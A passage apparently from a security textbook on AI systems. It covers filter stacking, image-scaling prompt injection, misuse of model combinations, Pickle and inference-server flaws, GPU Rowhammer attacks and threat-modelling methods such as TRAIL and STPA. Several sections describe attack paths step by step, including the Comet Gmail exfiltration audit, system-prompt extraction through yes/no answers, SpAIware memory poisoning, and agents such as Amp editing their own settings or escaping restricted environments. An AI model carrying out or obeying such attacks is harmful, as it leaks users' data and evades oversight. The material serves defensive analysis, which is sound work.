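The practical risk seems much smaller than that. The team tested roughly a million training samples and detected no memorised text, whereas earlier Gemma models had all memorised some. However, the privacy protection leaves the model only about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends such attack tests, partly because they can measure risks that a formal guarantee leaves out, such as the risk to a person who contributed ten records when the guarantee covers one.

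### Stacked safeguards

Developers often put one filter after another in the hope that the second will catch what the first misses. How much this helps depends on

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the misses raises the joint miss rate to 0.73%, nearly three times the rate for independent misses.

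Separate tests of the two filters cannot distinguish these cases, since each filter scores 95% in all of them. Testers have to run both filters on the same attacks and count how many get past both. VentureBeat's figures for adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 give a rough estimate of this overlap for a model and its safeguards. If the attacks with and without safeguards were comparable, about 30% of those that beat the model also beat the safeguards.

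Shared errors can also cause failures by accident, but an attacker deliberately looks for them. Two classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to share some blind spots, and the attacker needs to find only one. A different kind of check, such as the list of approved addresses for the Halden contract, is harder to defeat with the same input.

Repetition makes small miss rates much more serious. If a check stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For the pair of filters, that chance is 22% if the joint miss rate is 0.25%, and 99.4% if it is 5%. Repeated attempts on one target usually succeed less often than this calculation predicts, as the Opus figures showed.

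### Blocking repeated queries

If each query has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If software locks his account after five suspicious queries, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With 20 accounts, he has 100 attempts again. To stop him, the operator has to compare queries from different accounts, which creates the fourth side channel that Debenedetti and colleagues found.

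Attackers trying to fool an image classifier usually submit many slightly different versions of one picture. One detector for such attacks stores a fingerprint of every query from every user and rejects any new query that closely resembles an old one. This lets an attacker check whether another user has submitted a certain photograph by submitting it himself. If the system rejects it, somebody has already submitted that photograph or one much like it.

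The researchers submitted 1,000 pictures as ordinary users, then tested those pictures and 1,000 others. The attack correctly determined whether each one had been submitted. It can only confirm a guess, since the attacker needs the picture or something very close to it. A rejection does not reveal who sent the original, but the attacker may be able to infer this if only one person is likely to have the photograph. The same problem affects services that store a model's outputs so that people can check whether a text came from it. Anyone who can guess an answer closely enough can find out whether another user received it.

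A detector that kept each user's history separate would not leak in this way, but it could not recognise an attacker who spread queries across 20 accounts. Separate histories may still be good enough for an office assistant whose employer issues the accounts, since outsiders cannot easily open 20 of them. The choice is harder for a free public service, where opening many accounts is easier. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one. A single rejection would then reveal less, but they did not test how much less or how many extra attempts the attacker would gain.

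### Images that change when software resizes them

Most image models accept only certain sizes, so software shrinks large pictures first. Many shrinking methods use only some of the original pixels. For example, software might reduce a picture from 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 400 × 400 by keeping one pixel from each block of 100 and ignoring the other 99. An attacker who controls the pixels that are kept can make the small picture look entirely different from the large one.

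*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) was an early description of image-scaling attacks on deep-learning applications. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that a person who reviews the full-size image can see something harmless while the model receives malicious content. The resizing code works as its programmers intended, and the model may describe the resized image perfectly. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), a model that resists adversarial examples is no safer, because it receives a clean picture of whatever the attacker chose.

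When a model reads text in images, content that becomes visible only after an image is resized can be a prompt injection. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports that an attack that adapted to the responses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with an average of 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt. This result covers one model, but the underlying problem is in the resizing software and does not depend on how well the model was trained. Resizing methods that give every pixel equal weight make the attack much harder. Showing reviewers and filters the resized image also helps, since that is the version the model processes.

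### Harmful tasks split between safe models

Components that combine to cause harm can belong to different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave an attacker access to a highly capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model that refused less often but couldn't do the work well. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so the attacker can give the difficult part to the capable model and the harmful part to the weaker one.

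In the main experiment, an attacker tried to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The attacker asked the strong model for a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, then had the weak model add the flaw. With Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, this succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in about 3% of cases at best. Splitting the task but giving both parts to the same model barely helped, so the gain came from combining the two models.

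The gain from Opus's help depended heavily on the weaker model. Mistral 7B, another open model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Opus, while the larger Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%. For scripts that attack other computers, Mixtral's rate rose from 11% to 22%. Open models may therefore need less help as they improve. However, Jones and colleagues found that the combined success rate tended to rise with the quality of either model.

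The programming tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 judged the results because experts would have cost too much. The researchers made little effort to jailbreak the strong models, so combining models may not have been the easiest attack at the time. But the method would still work if jailbreaks became impossible, because the strong model never receives a request it should refuse.

A developer that tests only its own model will miss attacks that combine it with other models. Jones and colleagues recommend testing each model together with others that an attacker could obtain, and repeating the tests throughout deployment, because another company's release can allow new combinations. These tests would show the developer how much its model adds to what an attacker can already do, but would not give it any control over the other models.

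## Vulnerabilities in the software and hardware that run models

To use a model, someone has to download it, load it into a server and run it on a processor. Each step relies on ordinary software or hardware, which machine-learning security researchers largely neglected at first. In *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, Chen and Babar (2022) found 52 papers on threats, of which 30 concerned the model, 15 the data and only 7 the rest of the system. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) later examined 854 machine-learning software repositories. The most frequent flaws were already well known: denial of service (making a program stop responding), failure to check inputs, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data.

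Most of the flaws below have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and many have a severity score out of 10.

### Model files that run code

Pickle, a file format built into the Python programming language, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out when a program loads the file. These instructions can fill in a model's parameters, but they can also call other functions installed on the computer, including ones that run system commands. An attacker can therefore publish a model file that runs a command of the attacker's choosing as soon as someone loads it. The command has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file, so it may be able to copy the user's documents or passwords.

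Safetensors and GGUF are newer formats that hold only data, with no instructions for the loading program to run. Many developers still use Pickle. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,023 recent repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found Pickle files in 9.3%, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that downloads of repositories with Pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025. That estimate probably overstates how many people load Pickle files because, as *PickleBall* (2025) notes, developers often keep the old file in the repository after converting a model to Safetensors.

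A restricted loader makes Pickle safer by blocking any function not on an approved list, but it also rejects some harmless models. According to Qin and colleagues, the loader described in *PickleBall* failed on 51 of 252 harmless models.

Scanners inspect a file without loading it. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan, which wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in Qin and colleagues' tests. These included all 21 files in the study that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", its most serious warning. Users who see many false alarms may start ignoring the real ones. The team's own scanner, DITTO, also considers how a file uses each function. It wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless files and caught all 92 malicious ones. But the researchers assembled those 92 themselves, and an attacker who knows how DITTO works could try a different attack.

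Restricted loaders can also have bugs. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reports that a model file could run commands on the user's computer even in this mode. The flaw had a severity of 9.3, and PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed it. A second flaw in the same mode followed in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes how a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives a severity of 8.8, and PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it.

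In both cases, a manipulated model file triggers a conventional bug. Testing the model's answers would not protect against this, because the tester has to load the file first.

### Code supplied with a model

A safe file format does not protect a server that also runs code from the model's repository. Some models come with such code because standard software does not yet support their design. vLLM, an open-source server for large language models, has a `trust_remote_code` setting that lets users forbid this code from running.

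In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) reported that vLLM could run a repository's code at startup without checking the setting, a flaw with a severity score of 8.8. The fix missed two model-specific files that turned on the permission regardless of the user's choice. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes this as an incomplete fix for earlier flaws, and according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, the problem lasted until version 0.18.0.

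NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes another vulnerability, which vLLM 0.22.0 fixed. One of vLLM's security checks used a Python `assert` statement. Python skips these statements in optimised mode, so a malicious model could run code on a server started in that mode.

These are failures of complete mediation. The developers had written checks, but some ways of loading a model bypassed them. Fixing these routes one at a time leaves the undiscovered ones open. If every part of the server had to use a single loading function, reviewers would have one place to inspect.

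### Compromised packages

A server also depends on packages, which are other people's software that an installer downloads automatically. An attacker can publish a package or model under a name that resembles a well-known one, or take over the real one. On March 24, 2026, attackers took over LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use models from many companies.

FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to Python's public package index, found that LiteLLM 1.82.8 stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of servers that one system manages. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was enough to trigger the theft. Version 1.82.7 contained the same malicious code, but there it ran only if a program loaded the package. The index quarantined LiteLLM within a few hours.

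LiteLLM suspected that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building releases. LiteLLM's statement, relayed in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, said that users of its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were not affected because the image pinned its packages, specifying an exact version of each instead of taking the newest. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean release, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt process with isolated environments. LiteLLM also published checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, for the releases it had audited, so that users could detect a changed file by recalculating its checksum.

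Pinning can conflict with patching. Anyone who installed each LiteLLM release immediately was at risk that day, but a server pinned to an old version of vLLM keeps its known flaws until somebody updates it. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes at once but wait a few days before taking routine updates, since other people may discover a bad release in that time.

### Bugs in the inference server

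An inference server runs a model and accepts requests from users. Some vLLM servers accept video as well as text. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker could run any command on such a server by sending it a link to a malicious video.

The attack combined two bugs. The first was that vLLM's error message for an invalid image contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses to make it harder for an attacker to aim a buffer overflow. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778*, the leaked address reduced the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about 8. The second bug was a buffer overflow in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images, which let the attacker take control.

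Averlon rates the flaw's severity at 9.8. A default vLLM installation did not require users to log in, and according to GitLab's entry, the attack could work even on servers that did. vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

Better model training could not have stopped this attack, because the bug was in code that prepares the video for the model. A person who can run commands on the server may also be able to read other users' prompts or replace the model. The usual software remedies apply. Operators can install the update, require a login, and isolate the decoder from the rest of the server. Developers can write decoders in a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved.

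Messages between servers need similar care because an attacker may already control one of the machines. The connection between them is therefore a trust boundary, even if one company owns both. Large deployments often split the work on a request across several machines, which pass intermediate results to one another. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* lists a flaw in the service that transfers these results, CVE-2025-47277, which could let an attacker run code on the receiving machine by sending it specially prepared data. The flaw affected only installations that used one transfer method with an older version of vLLM's engine, and an update fixed it.

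### Data in shared GPU memory

Large models usually run on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once and has its own memory, which holds the model's parameters (also called weights), users' prompts and unfinished answers. Cloud companies sometimes let several customers take turns on one GPU. If the software does not clear the memory between turns, the next customer may be able to read what is left. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier attacks that recovered rendered images and the outputs of machine-learning models this way. The usual fix is to clear memory before another program can use it.

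Clearing memory does not protect data that is still in use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They corrupted an entry for their own program in the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. The program could then access all the GPU's memory, including other users' data, and it read secret encryption keys and the weights of a language model.

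They corrupted the entry with *Rowhammer*, an attack that exploits a physical weakness of memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electric charge in one of many closely packed rows. Reading the same rows repeatedly makes charge leak from neighboring rows until a bit there flips. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the affected row.

### Bit flips that change a model

A single flipped bit can ruin a model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, five of which encode a power of two. In a typical small weight, the highest of these five bits is 0. Changing it to 1 raises the exponent by 16, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. This error then affects every calculation that uses the weight.

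*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that a single bit flip on an A6000 GPU lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%, depending on the model. A conventional hardware flaw changed the models' behaviour without any retraining, and testing them before deployment would not have revealed the problem. *GPUBreach* cites research in which bit flips jailbroke large language models, so an attacker may be able to remove a safeguard and leave the rest of the model working.

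An attacker can also destroy a model's accuracy without changing its weights. Another *GPUBreach* experiment altered one instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that does much of the arithmetic for models, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not have revealed the change.

Both attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores a few extra bits with each piece of data so that the GPU can correct one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, which can slow the GPU by up to 10% and takes about 6% of its memory. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

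GPUThor, a newer attack from the same group, produced enough bit flips to defeat ECC. In one set of tests on the A6000 with ECC on throughout, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also used a program without special permissions to take control of the host computer. Finding suitable memory locations took about four days, after which the program needed less than two minutes to gain access to the GPU's memory. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports takeovers on four types of card with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The team saw no flips on the GPUs it tested that use HBM, the memory common in large data centres.

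According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computers for research, NVIDIA now advises combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's main memory the GPU can reach. NVIDIA says a correctly configured IOMMU can block the host takeover or substantially limit it. The experiments support the weaker claim, that it substantially limits the takeover. The researchers found 26 usable double-bit errors, but the takeover they built on these required the IOMMU to be off. They also found one usable triple-bit error, which ECC did not detect, and used it to take over the host with the IOMMU on.

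A driver update alone does not fix the flaw, which has no CVE number. NVIDIA also recommends watching for unusual memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. Giving each customer a separate card prevents attacks between customers, but a single untrusted program on a vulnerable card can still take over the host. The Next Web reports that the attack code will become public on November 15.

### Timing and traffic

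An attacker can sometimes learn what another user asked by timing the server's answers, without reading any memory. Many servers save the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If two rival companies use a service that shares these results between customers, one can submit "Summarise the termination clause of the Halden contract" and see whether the answer starts unusually fast. A fast start would suggest that someone had already sent a prompt with the same beginning.

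The rival has to guess a whole block of tokens correctly, because servers generally save results in blocks of several tokens and only a complete match saves time. A block of 16 tokens with 50,000 possibilities each has 50,000¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁵, combinations. But if the block belongs to a standard letter and only the name is unknown, he needs to try only the plausible names. The operator can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer. Customers can still share the saved results for the system prompt, which contains nothing private to any of them, so much of the speed gain remains.

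Network traffic can also leak information, because encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size of each message. If a chatbot sends each token separately as the model produces it, someone watching the network can estimate each token's length, and a long sequence of lengths may reveal the topic. Adding random padding or sending several tokens at once makes this harder, but padding increases the amount of data sent, and grouping tokens makes the text appear less smoothly.

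*GPUBreach* documents a timing leak in the hardware layer. Lin and colleagues kept an A6000's memory nearly full and timed their own requests for more. Some requests took longer because the driver had to move other data out of the way, and these delays revealed when it had created a new page table. They used this information to steer new page tables into memory locations where they already knew they could flip a bit. NVIDIA told them it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

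### What a signature proves about a model

A digital signature lets a user check that a file, such as a model's weights, came from the holder of a particular secret key and has not changed since. The check would fail if an attacker replaced the model on a download site. But an attacker who controlled the publisher's release process, as the LiteLLM attackers apparently did, might be able to sign the malicious version. A valid signature on the stored file also does not protect against a bit that flips after the weights are loaded into memory.

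A signature also does not show how the model behaves. Suppose a dishonest employee at the publisher trains the office assistant's model to send any draft that mentions Halden to the rival. The publisher signs the weights and distributes them as a Safetensors file. The signature is genuine, and a Pickle scanner finds nothing because the file contains no code. A reviewer could search ordinary source code for the rival's address, but the weights are billions of numbers, and no reliable method exists for finding such a rule in them.

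Provenance records list the data and software used to make a model, so if someone later discovers that a data set was poisoned, developers can still use them to identify which models need retraining. When vLLM has a flaw, developers can correct the faulty lines, and users can tell from the version number whether they have the fix. But retraining a model to remove one behaviour may alter others, so the operator has to test each new version even when its signature is valid.

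## Threat and hazard analysis of a whole system

An attacker might reach the Halden contract through an email, a model file, a bug in a video decoder or a weakness in a memory chip, and no company can guard every route equally well. Security engineers choose which routes to guard by *threat modelling*, which means working out what an attacker could want from a system, how they might get it and what would stop them.

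A common way to analyze threats to a system that contains a machine-learning model is to keep the ordinary threat model for the software and add a list of attacks on models. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements Microsoft's existing practice in this way. An added list can leave gaps, because each team can meet its own requirements without anyone checking how those requirements fit together. The alternative is a single threat model that covers the model and the software together. Adelin Travers of the security consultancy Trail of Bits gave a conference talk titled *Holistic ML Threat Models* (2024).

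Suppose three teams review Ruth's office assistant, but none is assigned to follow an email from the inbox to the outgoing mail. The model team finds that injected instructions rarely succeed. The software team confirms that only someone logged in as Ruth can send email in her name, and the privacy team confirms that searches return only files she may open. All three findings are correct, but the rival's white-type email can still get the contract. Its instructions need to succeed only once, and the assistant then carries them out with Ruth's login and permissions.

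Trail of Bits says in *AI/ML Security*, a page advertising its services, that AI failures occur where machine learning, application security, systems and cryptography meet. The firm has a commercial interest in this view because it sells reviews covering all four areas, but Evtimov and colleagues reported similar flaws from inside Microsoft.

The word "threat" can cause confusion. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* points out that some people mean threats to a machine-learning system and others mean threats from it. The white-type email involves both, since the email is a threat to the assistant, which then becomes a threat to the contract.

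### An audit of a browser assistant

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity, with an assistant that can read pages and operate the browser for the user. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it before launch, and *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the firm did so.

The threat analysis divided Perplexity's browser product into two zones, the user's computer and the company's servers, and listed the tools that moved data between them. These tools could fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history. The asset to protect was the user's Gmail account, which the browser could open because the user was already logged in. An attacker who could influence the assistant had a way to steal email if one tool could open Gmail and another could send data to an outside address.

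The testers then built several attacks that used this path. In one, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains instructions for the assistant to fetch three "fragments" and combine them by visiting an address that includes their text. The first fragment's address redirects to Gmail. The assistant therefore copies the user's emails into the final address and, by visiting it, sends them to the attacker's server.

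Another version added a fake system warning with accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A team that tried only the corrected text might have concluded that the assistant was safe, even though both versions relied on the same path from the web page to Gmail and out again. Trail of Bits does not report how often each attack worked, so the audit shows that the path was usable but not how reliably.

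### From assets to controls

Trail of Bits (2025) describes TRAIL, its threat-analysis procedure for software of any kind. The procedure needs a few additions when the system contains a model.

The analysis starts with what the owner could lose. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* for putting assets first, now that agents act through existing applications. Ruth's employer would list the contract, her mailbox and, because the assistant writes in her name, her reputation. The employer would then list the outcomes it cannot accept, such as an outsider obtaining a draft or her clients receiving an email she never intended to send.

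Next, the analysts draw a diagram of every component and every route by which data moves between them. For a model, this includes the training data, the text that retrieval adds to the prompt, and any saved notes, which carry data from one request to those made on later days. The diagram also includes shared services, because leaving one out can make connected components look isolated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in 2026 in which agents in separate restricted environments communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for software packages.

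Even a yes-or-no answer is a data flow. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security consultancy NCC Group, gives an example. A service has a model judge whether a joke is funny. The service returns an error unless the model answers "funny" or "unfunny", so users never see any other text from the model. But an attacker can submit a "joke" that tells the model to answer "funny" if the system prompt begins with a letter from A to M. Each answer halves the possibilities, so one letter takes at most five questions (2⁵ = 32, more than 26), and a prompt of 1,000 letters takes about 5,000. The model will sometimes answer wrongly, but the attacker can repeat a question until he is confident of the answer.

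The analysts then mark the trust boundaries. In TRAIL, a boundary goes wherever a security control separates two components, or should. The analysts pair each connection with each kind of attacker who might use it, concentrating on connections that cross a boundary. Most pairs need only a moment's thought, but going through them all makes it harder to overlook one. The analysis can reveal weaknesses even when every component works as designed. When Trail of Bits examined Pacman, the program that installs software on Arch Linux, it noted that Pacman takes the newest version of a package from any source the user has configured. An attacker who controls one source could therefore replace another source's package by publishing a higher version number.

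When a system includes a model, the most important addition to its threat analysis is the assumption that an attacker can choose the model's output whenever untrusted text reaches its input. This is deliberately pessimistic, and would usually be false for Opus 5, which resisted nearly all the injected instructions in Gray Swan's tests. Analysts assume it so that they can work out what could happen when an injection succeeds.

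nccdavid goes further and recommends denying a model access to anything that an attacker should not have. Applied literally, this would prevent Ruth's assistant from reading her mail. A more practical reading restricts what the assistant can do after a stranger's text has entered the prompt, and leaves it freer when the prompt contains only Ruth's words and her own files.

The analysts trace the paths from each point where untrusted text enters the system to any consequential action. Such actions include sending an email, but also saving a note, because the note can affect later requests, and displaying a picture, because the user's software may contact an outside server to fetch it.

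The analysts rank the paths by how much effort each would take the attacker and how much harm it would do, much as a full TRAIL review rates each finding by difficulty and severity. Easy attacks deserve particular attention, since an attacker has little reason to calculate an adversarial example if a plainly worded email would work. Finally, the analysts choose controls. Trail of Bits recommends several overlapping controls where possible, in case one fails, and both a quick fix and a longer-term one.

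### The procedure applied to the office assistant

Five of the paths to the Halden contract might look like this:

| Way in | Path to a consequential action | Cost to the attacker | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | The model produces a tool call that sends the draft to the rival | One email | One draft leaks | Approved recipients, checked by the code that sends mail |
| Email text | The assistant saves an instruction as a note, which enters later prompts | One email | Later drafts may leak too | Ruth confirms each note |
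| Email text | The answer contains an image whose address includes the draft, and Ruth's screen fetches it | One email | One draft leaks | No images from outside servers |
| Email attachment | A bug in a decoder lets the attacker run code on the server | A known bug that nobody has patched, or the skill to find a new one | Every user's files may leak | Isolated decoder, prompt updates |
| Training data | The model learns to send drafts about Halden to the rival | Access to the vendor or its data | Drafts leak until someone notices | Approved recipients, tests of each new model |

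The list of approved recipients blocks the first path. It also blocks the last one, and it prevents a planted note from sending drafts by email. But it has no effect on the image, because showing Ruth an answer does not involve sending mail. If cᵢ is the cost of the i-th path that remains open, an attacker who knows the system needs to pay only

W = min cᵢ.

If the company closes only the first path, W still requires only one email. Closing that path prevents accidents and stops attackers who try only the obvious route, but the company gains little against an informed attacker until it has closed all three of the easiest paths. A filter on incoming email would affect all three, but it would miss some attacks and have no effect on the training data.

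### STRIDE, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

Several published lists help analysts find threats they might otherwise miss. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s, stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have). Analysts consider each kind for every part of the diagram.

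Repudiation is a threat if the log records only that Ruth's account sent the draft, because nobody can later establish whether she asked for it to be sent or a stranger's email caused it. STRIDE has no separate category for prompt injection, but analysts can treat it as tampering with the prompt, or as elevation of privilege, since it lets an outsider act with Ruth's permissions.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage and includes case studies that give analysts examples of complete attacks. Foundjem and colleagues compiled 93 threats, taking 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers, and reported several that ATLAS did not cover. They used a language model to extract the threats, so the counts depend partly on its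 accuracy.

The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, provides a common vocabulary for describing attacks. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This especially helps readers interpret test results, because an attack success rate of 0.2% means little unless they know whether the attackers could see the model's answers and adapt to them.

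A team still has to trace the paths from entry points to assets in its own product. An attack from a catalogue matters only if its entry point has a path to an asset, and the product may have paths that no catalogue includes.

### Eleven attacks on commercial agents

Christodorescu et al. and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classify their eleven attacks by the security principle each one violated. Three of the five principles are least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance of the trusted computing base. The fourth, secure information flow, requires keeping sensitive data out of places that should not have it. The fifth, which they call the human weak link, requires designers to account for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

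The 2026 paper's table marks all eleven attacks as violations of secure information flow and six of them as violations of least privilege too. Those six include the attack on Microsoft Copilot, a leak from the coding agent Claude Code, and two attacks on Devin, another coding agent. In one of the Devin attacks, a malicious web page got Devin to start a web server that exposed all its files, then make the server public with a tool meant for testing. In the other, Devin sent secret keys to the attacker with its ordinary tools. In the fifth attack, the code editor Cursor leaked credentials after reading a malicious ticket in a task tracker, but only if the developer had switched off approvals. In the sixth, "AI ClickFix", a web page got an agent to copy and run a command.

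Complete mediation failed in three cases, one of which was Copilot. In the second, a file uploaded to DeepSeek's chatbot contained an encoded script that ran in the victim's browser and stole the token that kept them logged in. In the third, an attack got a model to output control codes, which were then executed by a terminal, the window in which users type commands.

Two attacks tampered with the trusted computing base. One planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and the other got the coding agent Amp to edit its own settings file, for instance by adding commands to the list of those it could run without approval. The table also marks two cases under the human weak link: ClickFix and an attack in which ChatGPT's browsing agent copied a user's personal details from a logged-in website to the attacker's page.

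These counts are not frequencies, because the researchers chose the cases and took ten of the eleven from the blog of one co-author, Johann Rehberger, who specialises in such attacks. The papers also use "secure information flow" broadly in the classification, applying it to Devin's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source. Almost any prompt injection would qualify under that meaning, which helps explain the score of eleven out of eleven.

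Some of the classifications are also debatable. The 2026 paper's text adds least privilege to the ChatGPT case, but its table and the 2025 text do not. For Cursor, the text lists four principles but the table lists only two. The cases are more useful as a check on a team's diagram. If one of these attacks would work against the product but the diagram shows no path for it, the diagram is incomplete.

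The ChatGPT case, SpAIware, which Rehberger published in 2024, is a good test because it unfolded over time. The attack began when ChatGPT's Mac app processed a malicious document or web page that made it store the attacker's instructions in Memories, a feature that carries information about the user into later conversations. From then on, the app displayed invisible images whose web addresses contained the user's messages. The app sent those messages to the attacker's server when it requested the images, so one malicious document could expose every later conversation, even those unrelated to it.

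The attack crossed two unguarded boundaries, one between the document and the memory and one between the app and the attacker's server. OpenAI's fix added a check on the addresses ChatGPT connects to. This made it harder to get data out, but it cannot prevent a planted memory from distorting later answers. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore also recommend cleaning data before it enters the memory, or at least asking the user first. They caution that software often uses a trained classifier to judge whether text or an address is safe, and the classifier can make mistakes.

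### Finding hazards without an attacker

Threat modelling might not reveal that the assistant could confuse two people called Tom. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is better suited to such problems. Engineers use it in aviation and other fields where accidents can happen without any component breaking.

In STPA, analysts describe a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Ruth controls the assistant through her requests, for example, and the assistant controls the mail program through tool calls. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. They then go through each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to send a draft, this might produce:

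| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The lawyer does not get the contract before the deadline | The recipient check blocks her new address |
| Giving it causes harm | The draft goes to the wrong Tom | Two contacts share a name |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Tom gets a draft without Ruth's last changes | The search index is an hour old |
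| It stops too soon or continues too long | The assistant keeps forwarding a thread after Tom leaves the project | Nobody updates the list of members |

For each unsafe command, the analysts look for causes in the controllers, the feedback and the connections, then write a constraint to prevent it. All of these examples can happen without an attacker, although a malicious email could also cause the second.

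*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. A new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting but mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Reading the calendar and sending email are both legitimate, but the combination reveals the user's medical information.

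The researchers first listed what each affected group values, including colleagues who never use the agent, and then identified the losses each group could suffer. The user could lose privacy, and colleagues, who value timely notice, could miss a change. These losses led to two requirements: the emails must omit private information, and everyone invited must hear promptly about changes. A company that considered only the leak might block all email after the agent has read the calendar, which would protect private information but prevent the agent from notifying colleagues of changes.

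They then turned the requirements into precise rules and checked them with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. The check used a simplified description of the agent in which all the data carries correct privacy labels. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent.

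### Coding agents inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a much larger system, a company that develops advanced AI and lets its own coding agent change its software. They used public documents from several developers to describe a generic company with the usual precautions, such as monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what the agent can run.

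One analysis examined a system with three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent itself. The losses it aimed to prevent included the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. One hazard was that the safeguards no longer matched what the current model could do. The unsafe commands included an order to stop the agent that the oversight team gave too late, after the agent had produced something harmful.

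This can happen even if the monitor recognises the problem and the stop command works. The signal may sit in a queue, or the company's procedure for deciding may be slow. The order prevents the harm only if

t_signal + t_decision + t_stop < t_harm,

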